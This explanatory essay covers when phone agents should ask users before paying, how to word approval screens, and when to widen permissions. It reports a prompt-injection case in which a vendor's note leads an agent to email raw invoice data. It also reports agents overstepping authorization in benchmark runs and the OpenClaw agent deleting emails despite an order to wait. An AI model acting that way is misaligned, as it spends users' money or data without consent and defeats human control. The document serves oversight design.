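A request can be worth making even if the user catches few mistakes. For a $30 order with a 5% chance of error, a catch rate of 13.6% saves 20 cents on average, twice the cost of asking. In the Android laboratory study, 20% of participants could describe canceling an installation because of an app's permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that such a minority could protect everyone else by warning them in app reviews. Reviews wouldn't work for a phone agent's mistakes, because nobody else sees the wrong address on one user's order.

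The agent also has to respect a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that coding agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a request. If a phone user refuses the free trial, the agent shouldn't accept a different one on the next page.

The experiments give little reason to rely on the prospect of blame to keep people careful. The students knew they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps, and their catch rate still fell to 55%. Anthropic's testers knew someone was evaluating them and missed 86% of the dangerous commands. Neither experiment had a comparison group without this pressure, so people might have done even worse without it.

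Approval also establishes who is responsible. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies and regulators treat human oversight as a source of accountability, and that the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. But they object that the work of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it. If an agent orders the wrong dinner, the company can point to the user's "Yes", as Google's terms for Gemini allow, but this doesn't correct the order and may reduce the pressure on the company to prevent such mistakes.

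A better reason to ask before a payment is that, as noted earlier, being certain about an order doesn't give the agent permission to spend the user's money. The formula counts only the mistakes that a request prevents, so it leaves out the value of the user's control over spending. That value justifies one request at checkout, or permission given in advance, even for a user who rarely catches a mistake, but it doesn't justify a separate request about the spring rolls.

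## Writing a request the user can judge

Stopping before payment gives the user control only if they can tell what they are approving. Suppose a version of Gemini that was allowed to pay stopped at a delivery app's checkout page and asked, "Allow Gemini to continue?" A user who had turned to another app would have to open the delivery app to find out what "continue" meant, or tap "Allow" without knowing.

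### Rewriting "Allow Gemini to continue?"

This version, with an invented restaurant, gives the user enough to decide:

> **Pay $55 for dinner from Thai Garden?**
>
> To your home, about 6:35
>
> Set meal for four, medium spicy. You said no allergies.
>
> Changed: the app was set to deliver to your office.
>
> You may not be able to cancel once the kitchen starts.
>
> Answer by 6:20 to eat by 7. No answer, no order.
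>
> Pay $55 | Change something | Don't order

The first line now names the action, the amount and the recipient. Under European payment rules, someone approving a remote payment must similarly see the amount and the payee, and a change to either voids the approval (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, *Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026). *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), which describes a safeguard for customer-service agents, extends this to other actions, with each confirmation allowing one unchanged action to be carried out once. A user who taps "Pay $55" therefore hasn't approved a total of $58, or the agent tapping "Place order" again if the page hangs.

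The next two lines cover what the agent is most likely to have got wrong, including an answer the user gave earlier and may want to correct. The "Changed" line appears only when the agent has altered something the user might not expect or has departed from the instruction, for example by going $3 over the limit. If it appeared every time with the words "No changes", users would soon learn to skip it.

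*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests marking how reversible an action is with green, yellow or red. Words are more useful here because they can specify when the user can no longer cancel. The guide also recommends a third button for changing the action, so a user who wants milder food doesn't have to reject the whole order.

Software outside the model should copy the address and total from the checkout page into the request, because an agent that has mistaken the office address for the user's home address will write "home". Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers for actions that an attacker had tampered with. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's own description, and 98% when they saw a card that software had built from the action. This shows only that the card contained enough information to detect the attacks, not that people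 would notice it. On a phone, the software has to read the address from the screen and can also misread it, so the request should include a picture of that part of the page.

The model may still add an explanation, but *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, puts the software's warning above that explanation. This matters because the model can give a calm reason for a dangerous action.

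If the action sends a message, the request should show the whole message. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use a desktop agent for five tasks, including emailing a professor. Trust dropped most sharply for the email, to 3.10 out of 5, and the students' wish for the agent to ask first was strongest there, at 4.65. Students disliked the agent acting without a preview even when they rated the result a success.

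### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Some requests describe the next action accurately and still mislead. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed emails to the auditor and the file name is unremarkable, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

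Suppose an agent is ordering dinner for a user who has said "no subscriptions", and it switches the menu to member prices before filling the cart. The membership starts only when the agent taps "Place order". If the agent just asks to pay $50 to a restaurant the user likes, the user won't know about the membership, so the request also needs to include the line "This order also starts a membership at $10 a month."

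Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen around such consequences. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action, taken from a log that the agent can't edit. Above the buttons, it shows the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The user can open the log entries behind that statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the restriction.

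To test it, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each one of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, and half the requests broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 0.210 |
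| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 0.187 |
| The action, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 0.164 |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 0.143 |

The last column is the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right. Zero is perfect, and someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25.

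Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organizing them around the consequence lowered harmful approvals by another 8 percentage points compared with the log, but with only 20 people per screen, the true effect could be anything from a 20-point fall to a 4-point rise. People decided about five seconds faster with this version than with the log, but took twice as long as with the short description.

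The consequence screen didn't help with violations that passed through several intermediate steps. People approved 7 out of 30 of these with the log and the same number with the consequence screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too compressed for such cases and suggest showing the chain step by step.

The experiment also relied on the statement of the consequence being correct. In a separate test, the software that produces these statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and couldn't decide on six. In the seven missed cases, a user who trusts the screen could be worse off because it would look reassuring. Hossain and colleagues propose testing people with wrong statements next.

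A fuller screen isn't worth showing for every action. Compared with the short description, the consequence screen took people 17 seconds longer and led them to refuse 6 percentage points more of the legitimate requests. If those differences are real, and a correct order is worth $10 to the user, the extra refusals cost 58 cents per order and the extra time costs 17 cents. For a $30 mistake, the consequence screen is then worthwhile only if the agent's chance of error is above about 8%. For a $500 mistake, the threshold is about 0.5%. A dinner request can therefore stay a few lines long unless an earlier step has changed what the payment does.

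### Delays, typing and other ways to make people look

A clear request doesn't help someone who taps without reading it. In *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013), 872 people dismissed the same dialog repeatedly for a few minutes. Then one line in it changed to an instruction to press "No". At most 20% noticed the first time, even when bright colors highlighted the line. Between 44% and 74% noticed if they had been required to wait for an animation, swipe across the line or retype it, and retyping worked best.

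A delay seems to help when it directs people to the important detail. In another of their experiments, a dialog asked people to install software from either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". A five-second delay, with a highlight that moved to the publisher's name, cut installations of the fake from 61% to 31% and hardly affected installations of the real one. But in a smaller test with a different dialog, doubling the delay to ten seconds mostly made people less willing to approve any request, lowering approvals of harmful ones from 27% to 19% and of harmless ones from 36% to 24%.

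In *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues tested two measures on 1,320 people, who saw warnings next to suspicious links in emails. Those who could proceed only by clicking the link's real address inside the warning followed 39% of the dangerous links, compared with 49% for the others. A delay of two to five seconds lowered the share from 51% to 42%, and the main test found no clear benefit from a longer delay. Both measures also made people avoid a safe link that the warning had flagged by mistake.

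Making people say what they expected worked best. In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) gave 1,573 Americans an inbox with some fake emails.

| After clicking a link, people had to | Fake links followed | Real links followed |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 74% | 91% |
| Confirm on a page that showed the address | 57% | 88% |
| Drag pieces of the address into place | 61% | 89% |
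| Identify the website by choosing, highlighting or typing it | 35% | 82% |

Dragging the pieces took effort but no judgment, and it worked no better than a plain confirmation page. The identification tasks added seven to ten seconds. They also caught misunderstandings, because someone who typed the site they thought they were visiting got a warning if the link led elsewhere. Typing lowered the rate at which misspelled addresses fooled people from 79% to 17%.

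A phone agent could use the same idea without a keyboard. It could ask the user to tap "Home" or "Office" before revealing where it plans to send dinner, and stop if the answer doesn't match the checkout page. This is too much work for every order. Lain and colleagues advise using such tasks only occasionally, and a designer could save them for a new address or an unusually large payment.

The three-week trial on students' phones showed that varying a request's appearance also slows the decline in attention. A designer can move or restyle the lines from one order to the next, as long as the buttons stay in place so that nobody pays by accident.

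The evidence that explanations help is weaker. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an experiment that made people wait 30 seconds for an AI's suggestion, decide before seeing it, or request it. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), these steps reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did, but users gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much friction can hurt performance and trust. Explanations can also make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues point out that when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues helped people find an agent's errors faster, those people's false confidence also rose.

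Warnings can also slow people down without changing what they decide. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 42 students simulated phone transfers in *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior*. Adding a warning lengthened the average decision from 1.7 to 2.4 seconds but didn't change how often they refused. In a second experiment, red warnings and commands led to more refusals than blue warnings and reminders. But the transfers differed only in amount. There was no fraud to detect, so the extra refusals don't show better judgment.

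### Small screens, lock screens and voice

Most of these experiments took place on computers, and Petelka and colleagues excluded phone users. A phone shows less at once, so the order of the lines matters more. The amount, the recipient, the address, any change and any new membership should be visible without scrolling. The list of dishes can appear after a tap.

A lock-screen notification has room for even less. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists approving a flagged request from a notification as one way an approval can go wrong, because the warning may not fit. A notification about a payment should have no "Pay" button. It can show that dinner is ready to order and open the full request once the user unlocks the phone. This also keeps a bystander from reading the address or approving the order. The user can safely answer a question like "Medium or hot?" from the lock screen.

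Someone listening to a request can't glance back at the total, so a spoken version should be short and end by telling the user which word authorizes the payment: "Thai Garden, $55, to your home at 6:35. I changed the address from your office. Say 'pay' to order." *Authorization Closure Graph* accepts only an exact confirmation and treats any other reply as conversation. This is especially useful for speech, where a reply like "Yeah, but is it spicy?" could be mistaken for approval.

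A user who is walking can answer a spoken question about spice but may not be able to check a cart safely, so the agent should hold the payment request until they stop. If the user is driving, the agent should wait until the car is parked and should not accept a distracted "yes" in place of checking the cart. Many short trips will end within the 25 minutes to spare at checkout.

### When no answer comes

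A user's silence doesn't authorize a payment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent pause if the user doesn't reply and that the request say so in advance, so the rewritten version ends with "No answer, no order". The agent can keep the cart and send one reminder, perhaps at ten past six.

The request should expire at 6:20 because the facts in it will no longer be true. If the user taps "Pay $55" at 6:30, the food will arrive after 7:00, so the agent needs to ask again with the new time. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes the same treatment for when the user stops the agent. The software withdraws every open request, refuses any late answer, and sends the model a message that the user didn't decline the requests. Without that message, the model might treat the silence as a rejection of the restaurant and start filling another cart.

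An agent can sometimes proceed when a clarification request goes unanswered. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes that an agent may act on an assumption if it has checked the assumption, if the user has approved it, or if the agent tells the user about it while they can still undo the action. An agent that gets no reply about spice level can pick "medium" and show that choice at checkout. It can't guess about allergies this way, because the user may approve a dangerous guess without noticing.

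Taken literally, the third condition also lets the agent place the order and then tell the user while the restaurant still accepts cancellations. But a user who has missed the request and the reminder will probably miss that message too, and the kitchen may have started cooking by the time they look at their phone.

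## Widening an agent's permission as trust grows

A user who has approved 20 correct dinner orders may want the agent to start ordering without asking. Whether that is wise depends on how far they can trust it, and people use "trust" to mean three different things. *Reported trust* is how much people say they trust an agent. *Demonstrated trust* is how much they let it do without checking. *Warranted trust* is how much trust its record justifies, given how often it gets an action wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

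The trust users report, the way they handle approval requests, and the agent's actual reliability often don't match. A user may tell a researcher that they distrust an agent and still approve its requests unread because they are in a hurry. Another may trust it fully after it orders three dinners correctly, although an agent that gets one order in five wrong will get three in a row right about half the time.

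### What people say about trusting agents

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, personal finance and physical health, and rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. People wanted the agent to do more of a task if they trusted it more with that task, had already used AI for it, or expected to save money. Privacy worries made no clear difference after the researchers controlled for the other answers.

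The researchers also asked everyone who wanted some automation how the AI should do the task. In 48% of the answers, people wanted the AI to do it itself, and in 66% they wanted it to help or work alongside them (one answer could count as both). Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person stays involved or makes the final decision. The 8.8% is low for people wanting the final decision, but the researchers didn't ask about this directly, so other respondents may have taken it for granted. The survey covered imagined agents at one point in time, so it can't show whether trust grows with use.

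People also trust the same agent more with some actions than with others. In the desktop-agent study by Pochampally and colleagues, students strongly wanted the agent to ask first on the email task, but that wish averaged only 2.40 to 2.85 out of 5 for the other four tasks. Those four included the task with the highest stakes, checking which file to hand in for a grade. The agent only named a file, which the student could look at before submitting anything. The email task was also rated least successful, so some of the distrust may reflect poor emails. But one student who had told the agent to send the email once it was written still thought it should have stopped for a review.

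A designer should widen an agent's permission one type of action at a time. For example, a year of arranging dinners well does not justify letting the agent message the guests without asking.

### When an agent ignores a request to be asked

Reported trust can also fall when the agent makes no mistake. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, showed 30 students and professionals the logs of an agent helping an imaginary user over a week. In one log, the user takes a language class and says on day 1, "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." On day 2, the agent proposes a 15-minute session, waits for approval and books it. On day 4, it books a session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it did. The booking is correct and doesn't conflict with anything else.

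Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale after days 2, 4 and 7. When an agent went from respecting the user's wish to ignoring it, trust fell by 1.86 points on average, nearly half the scale's range. When an agent went back to respecting it, trust rose by only 1.27 points. For agents that asked, then didn't, then asked again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action appropriate.

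The participants judged someone else's agent from a log, and they already knew AI agents well. A real user might not notice an unrequested reminder, or might forgive it sooner. The study also measured only what people said, not what they would have let the agent do next.

Still, the result is a reason for caution about widening permission automatically. An agent that stopped asking because its record was good would look to its user just like the agent on day 4. It should offer to stop asking, and keep asking before it acts until the user accepts the offer.

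### How supervision changes with experience

Researchers can measure demonstrated trust by recording which operations people hand over to an agent. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes an interface built for this, in which users can perform each operation themselves or give it to the agent. The largest body of such data, from the coding agent Claude Code, appears in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

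| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran with no manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

In the first row, newer users had fewer than 50 past sessions and experienced users had about 750. In the second row, newer users had around 10. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's explanation is that people start by approving each action, then later let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

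That may be right, but the logs can't show whether the agent deserved the added trust. They record that a user let every command through, but not whether the user would have objected to any after looking at them. To find that out, someone would have to check a sample of the commands that ran without approval for mistakes. People whose projects the agent damaged may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would leave mostly satisfied users in the second column.

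The added interruptions are just as hard to interpret. When Claude classified the reasons for a large sample of them, 32% were made to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. And because Claude Code asked for every approval by default at the time, some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing the setting to suit their preferences. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that software practitioners step back as their confidence in an agent grows, but also that time pressure affects how closely they watch, even though it doesn't make the agent more reliable.

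Moving from approving each action to interrupting the agent when needed suits software development because people can test code before they release it. On a phone, this would work while the agent searches and fills the cart, but not for the payment, which takes one tap and is over before the user can stop it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent gets each order wrong with probability p, and the orders are independent. It then completes n orders without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

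p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 orders without a mistake, the agent's true error rate could plausibly still be as high as about 14%, or one wrong order in seven. It may be far lower, but 20 orders are too few to tell.

The asking formula then gives c/(qp) as the largest loss for which the agent can safely skip the question. The table uses two of the earlier examples. In the first, the user is watching, so a question costs $0.10, and they catch every mistake. In the second, the user is in another app, so a question costs $0.44, and they catch half of the mistakes.

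| Clean orders in a row | Highest compatible error rate | Largest loss to leave unasked, user watching | Largest loss to leave unasked, user in another app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $0.22 | $1.95 |
| 20 | 14% | $0.72 | $6.33 |
| 50 | 5.8% | $1.72 | $15 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $3.39 | $30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $10 | $89 |

After 20 orders without a mistake, the agent can stop asking about the dipping sauce. Before it could skip the confirmation that guards against a $30 loss, it would need 100 such orders if the user is distracted and misses half the mistakes, or about 900 if the user is attentive.

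These figures are cautious, since they assume the worst error rate the record allows. A designer could instead use Laplace's rule of succession, which is meant for someone who starts with no idea of the error rate. Under this rule, the chance that the next order is wrong is 1/(n + 2) after n clean orders, or 4.5% after 20. That is still too high for the agent to skip the request about the $30 loss.

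An agent's record can also leave out errors that the user missed. If the user notices only half of the wrong orders, 20 orders without a complaint are compatible with an error rate of 28%. The company that makes the agent can learn much more by checking thousands of orders from many users, but it has to check again when it changes the model or a delivery app changes its layout.

### Standing permissions, spending caps and undo periods

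A *standing permission* is a user's advance approval for a class of actions. It can cover an app, as Gemini's "Always allow" setting does, or a task, such as repeating an earlier order from Thai Garden. Permission for an app is simpler to give but covers far more actions.

People seem reluctant to settle permissions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved every action. A second group approved only the actions an AI model picked out. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four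 categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | AI model chose what to ask | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unneeded actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unneeded actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They answered fewer requests than the first group, but once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules, the saving in total time wasn't statistically clear. They also stopped the fewest unneeded actions. Of the 148 unneeded actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 on the spot, and the other 15 went ahead because of an "allow" rule.

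Yan's measure is a little strict. Someone who approves $12 travel insurance when asked has authorized it, even if the original task didn't call for it. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group that set rules, so the groups weren't fully random, and the difference from the AI-model group could be due to chance. But the experiment shows that a menu of broad categories can leave most decisions unchanged. "Spend money" covers both a repeat of last week's dinner and a lounge pass, so "ask" is a sensible answer. After the user has seen the agent work, a narrower offer such as "Repeat this order without asking, up to $60?" would be easier to accept or refuse.

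A *spending cap* limits the damage when the agent is wrong. With a cap of $60 per order and $120 per month, the user loses at most $120 a month, even if every order is a mistake. The cap must apply to the total, including fees and tips. A separate rule must forbid recurring charges, to cover offers like the free trial at step 8.

The cap is more reliable if something other than the model enforces it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses a *mandate*, a digitally signed statement of what the user has authorized. The user can sign one in advance with conditions such as a price limit, and the companies handling the payment can check the purchase against it. A mandate can stop a $90 order under a $60 limit, but not a $50 order for Thai food that the guests didn't want. It also doesn't protect the user when the agent goes through an ordinary checkout page and pays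 with the card stored in the app. A virtual card with a $60 limit would help in that case.

An *undo period* gives the user time to reverse an action. The agent can place the order and rely on the restaurant to accept a cancellation, or it can hold the order for ten minutes before placing it. Holding the order is safer because cancelling it doesn't depend on the restaurant. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, says that a person must also be able to pause the agent, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state. A phone agent therefore needs one switch that cancels every standing permission and any order on hold.

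Users also need to know what they have allowed. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, built a taxonomy of design questions from 11 agents and interviews with eight practitioners at a large technology company. They then checked it with 20 people, who booked rentals or shopped through a mock agent that a researcher secretly operated. User control and users' expectations of the agent are two of the taxonomy's four main categories. Permissions that change over time affect both, so the agent should list the current ones in one place, with the date the user gave each.

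### A rule for the dinner errand

A designer can combine these into a rule that loosens as the record grows. Suppose the user often repeats an earlier order, a wrong order costs them $30, and they are usually in another app. The agent can ask before paying. It can announce the order and hold it for ten minutes. Or it can order at once and report afterwards. If the user catches half the mistakes when asked, but notices and stops only 30% of them during a hold, and glancing at the announcement costs them ten cents, the average costs are:

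| | Average cost per order |
|---|---|
| Ask before paying | $0.44 + 0.5 × p × $30 |
| Hold for ten minutes | $0.10 + 0.7 × p × $30 |
| Order at once | p × $30 |

Holding an order is better than asking if the agent's error rate is below 5.7%, and ordering at once is better than holding if it is below 1.1%. If the agent assumes the highest error rate that a clean record allows, it can start holding orders instead of asking after 52 clean orders, and start ordering at once after 269. For someone who orders once a week, this takes one year and about five years, respectively.

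| Clean orders in a row | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | Asks about the details and asks before paying |
| 20 to 51 | Reuses the usual spice level and side dishes, and still asks before paying |
| 52 to 268 | Offers to place repeat orders after a ten-minute hold |
| 269 or more | Offers to place repeat orders at once and report them |

The last two rows apply only to the same dishes from the same restaurant, delivered home, for no more than $60 in total. If there is a new restaurant or a new guest, the agent asks its usual questions again. If the user says nothing during the hold, the agent may place the order because they gave permission earlier. Without that permission, it may not treat silence as approval.

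Under this rule, the agent loses permission faster than it gains it. If the 53rd order is wrong, the record is compatible with an error rate as high as nearly 9%, so the agent goes back to asking. It then needs 29 more clean orders before it can offer the hold again. If the same mistake comes after 269 clean orders, the highest error rate compatible with the record is below 2%, so the agent only goes back to the hold. A designer may prefer to have the agent go all the way back to asking if the app has just changed, because the old orders are then weaker evidence about the next one.

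Exceeding its permission should count against an agent more than an ordinary mistake. If the agent starts a membership to bring a $63 order under the limit, it should lose its standing permissions even if the user liked the dinner. Its clean record was a reason to expect correct orders within the limit, but an agent that ignores the limit could do things its past orders give no evidence about.

### How limits fail

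Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents go beyond what their users have allowed. They collected 44 real cases and turned them into 286 test tasks in areas such as travel, shopping and office work. In one, the user lets an agent consult a programming forum about an error, and the agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three sets of controlling software, for 6,864 runs in all.

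The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. Runs that completed the task were about as likely to include a forbidden action (19.1%). More reasoning did not change the overall rate. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted instructions for them (17.6%).

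These results don't mean that one dinner order in five would break its limits, because the researchers built their tasks around situations that had already led agents astray. But they counted only the violations they had defined beforehand, so they may have missed some. The agents mostly used programming interfaces and files, while a phone agent could also exceed its permission by misreading a screen. The tests left every forbidden action technically possible, to see whether the agents would keep to a limit stated only in words. That makes the results a good reason to set the $60 limit on the card as well as in the instruction.

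Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, software, reasoning effort and type of task, but agents may ask more in runs where they are already being careful. The user was also simulated and refused every forbidden proposal. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action let through 40% of the unneeded ones, so asking a real person would probably prevent less overstepping.

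A well-known failure in February 2026 shows how an agent's good record can mislead. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been trying OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a test inbox. It had worked well for weeks and gained Yue's trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue then moved it to a real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to wait for approval before acting.

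The agent began deleting emails. Yue ordered it to stop, couldn't stop it from a phone, and ran to the agent's computer to shut it down. When Yue confronted it, the agent replied, "I violated it. You're right to be upset," according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Accounts differ on the damage. Fortune (2026) quotes a speaker at a trade conference who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

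Yue said the instruction to wait had been lost in *context compaction*. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces older parts with a summary, which can leave things out. The real inbox was much larger than the test one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had removed the instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files beforehand. The agent's apology is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behavior without any record of why it acted.

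The agent ran on a computer, but the same failures could happen on a phone. Weeks of success with a small inbox were little evidence that the agent could handle a large one. The limit was a sentence in a conversation, so it could disappear, whereas software that blocked deletion until Yue tapped a button would have kept working. The stop command went to the misbehaving agent, so a phone's stop button should instead cut off the software that delivers the agent's taps.

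### The user's choice and other people's interests

Some users will want to skip the stages and let the agent order alone after 20 clean dinners. If only their own money is at stake, they should be able to. Even at 14%, the highest error rate compatible with that record, ordering at once costs them about $4.17 per order on average, compared with $2.53 if the agent asks. They may well think an undisturbed evening is worth the extra $1.65. People make similar choices when they let a utility company collect a varying amount from their bank account each month, and they aren't required to approve each bill.

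The user's choice to widen permission should be informed, though. Yan's participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, although those who set rules in advance stopped the fewest unneeded actions. The agent could state its record when it offers the permission: "I have placed 20 orders with no mistakes reported. That is too few orders to rule out an error rate of one in seven." It should also make each offer only once, because some users will eventually accept a repeated offer just to stop being asked.

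The argument from free choice is much weaker when someone else bears the loss. A guest with a nut allergy gains nothing when the agent interrupts the user less, and never agreed to the risk. Permission to pay without asking shouldn't also let the agent skip the question about allergies. The same goes for messages sent in the user's name and photos of other people.

The people affected by an agent's actions can give permission too. Otherwise, the agent would have to keep asking the user about harmless things, such as a daily message telling a partner that the user is on the way home. The partner may welcome the message, and four friends who eat together every Friday can tell the user about their allergies once and agree that the agent may rely on that information until something changes. The agent usually has to take the user's word that others have given permission, which is acceptable for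 a message about the commute. For the gravest harms to others, the agent should keep asking or hand the step over to the user, however good its record.

Whether the undo period comes before or after the agent places an order affects other people. If the user cancels a food order after it has been placed, the restaurant may have to throw food away. Holding the order for ten minutes first lets the user change their mind before anyone starts cooking.

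## Testing whether an agent asks at the right times

A user learns how reliable an agent is one order at a time, but the company that makes it can run thousands of test errands before release. For each errand, the company has to count the questions the agent should have asked but didn't, and the questions it asked that the user didn't need.

### Five measures

A question is *needed* if the agent would have got the step wrong without it, or if a fixed rule requires it, as with a payment. To find out whether the agent would have gone wrong, a tester can run the same step again with asking turned off. The tester can then measure:

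- the share of needed questions that the agent asked, which researchers call *recall*
- the share of its questions that were needed, or *precision*
- requests per task, the count that Mobile-Aptus reduced
- loss per task, the average cost of the mistakes that get through
- the catch rate, which only a trial with people can supply.

Suppose an agent runs 100 tasks, 10 of which need a question. It asks 30 questions, including 9 of the 10 that are needed. It has therefore asked 90% of the needed questions, but only 30% of the questions it asked were needed. The table compares this agent with two extreme agents, assuming that a missed question costs the user $5, an interruption costs $0.44, and the user's answers are always right.

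| | Never asks | The agent above | Asks in every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed questions asked | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Questions that were needed | None asked | 30% | 10% |
| Requests per task | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Loss per task | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0 |
| Loss plus the user's time | $0.50 | $0.18 | $0.44 |

The agent that asks every time has the highest task success of the three, but it burdens the user more than twice as much as the agent that asks 30 questions.

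Recent models show the same pattern. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave phone agents 130 incomplete instructions on a simulated iPhone. The agents could find some of the missing details in a log of the user's past activity, and only the user knew the rest. A question about anything in the log counted as unneeded. By default, Claude Sonnet 5 asked 26% of the needed questions and completed 39% of the tasks. When the researchers added a stage for asking questions before the task began, Sonnet 5 asked 85% of the needed questions and completed 54% of the tasks, but the share of its questions that were needed fell from 60.4% to 42.5%. It also sent the user 1.37 messages per task instead of 0.24. If each message costs the user ten cents, the extra stage is worthwhile when a failed task costs them more than about $0.77. If each message interrupts them in another app, the break-even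 point is about $3.40.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which tests coding and database agents, combine precision P and recall R in one score:

Ask-F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

An agent that fills four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. The score therefore penalizes constant asking, but it weights precision and recall equally, however serious each kind of mistake is. The agent in the worked example scores 45%. An agent with those precision and recall values swapped would get the same score, although it would miss seven needed questions and its mistakes would be twice as bad for the user.

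### Measuring false triggers

Precision also depends on what share of the test tasks need a question. If half of the 100 tasks had needed one, an agent that asked at the same rates would have asked 45 needed questions and about 12 unneeded ones, for a precision of 79% instead of 30%. InquireBench is an extreme case because every instruction in it calls for a question.

The *false trigger rate* doesn't depend on this mix. It is the share of situations calling for no action in which the agent acts anyway:

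false trigger rate = false triggers / situations that call for no action

In the worked example, 90 tasks needed no question. If the 21 unneeded questions each came in a different one, the rate is 21/90, or 23%. A tester can measure recall and the false trigger rate on separate sets of tasks and then work out the precision for any mix. If a fraction b of real tasks need a question, and the agent asks at most one per task, precision is

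bR / [bR + (1 − b)F]

where F is the false trigger rate. With b at 10%, this gives the same 30% as before.

*ProactiveMobile* (Kong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the false trigger rate to test agents that offer help without being asked. Each of the 3,660 test cases describes a user, the state of their phone, their surroundings and what they have just been doing, in words or screenshots. The agent must suggest a suitable action or stay silent. AI models proposed what the user might want, three people checked each case, and the researchers kept only the cases on which at least two of the three agreed.

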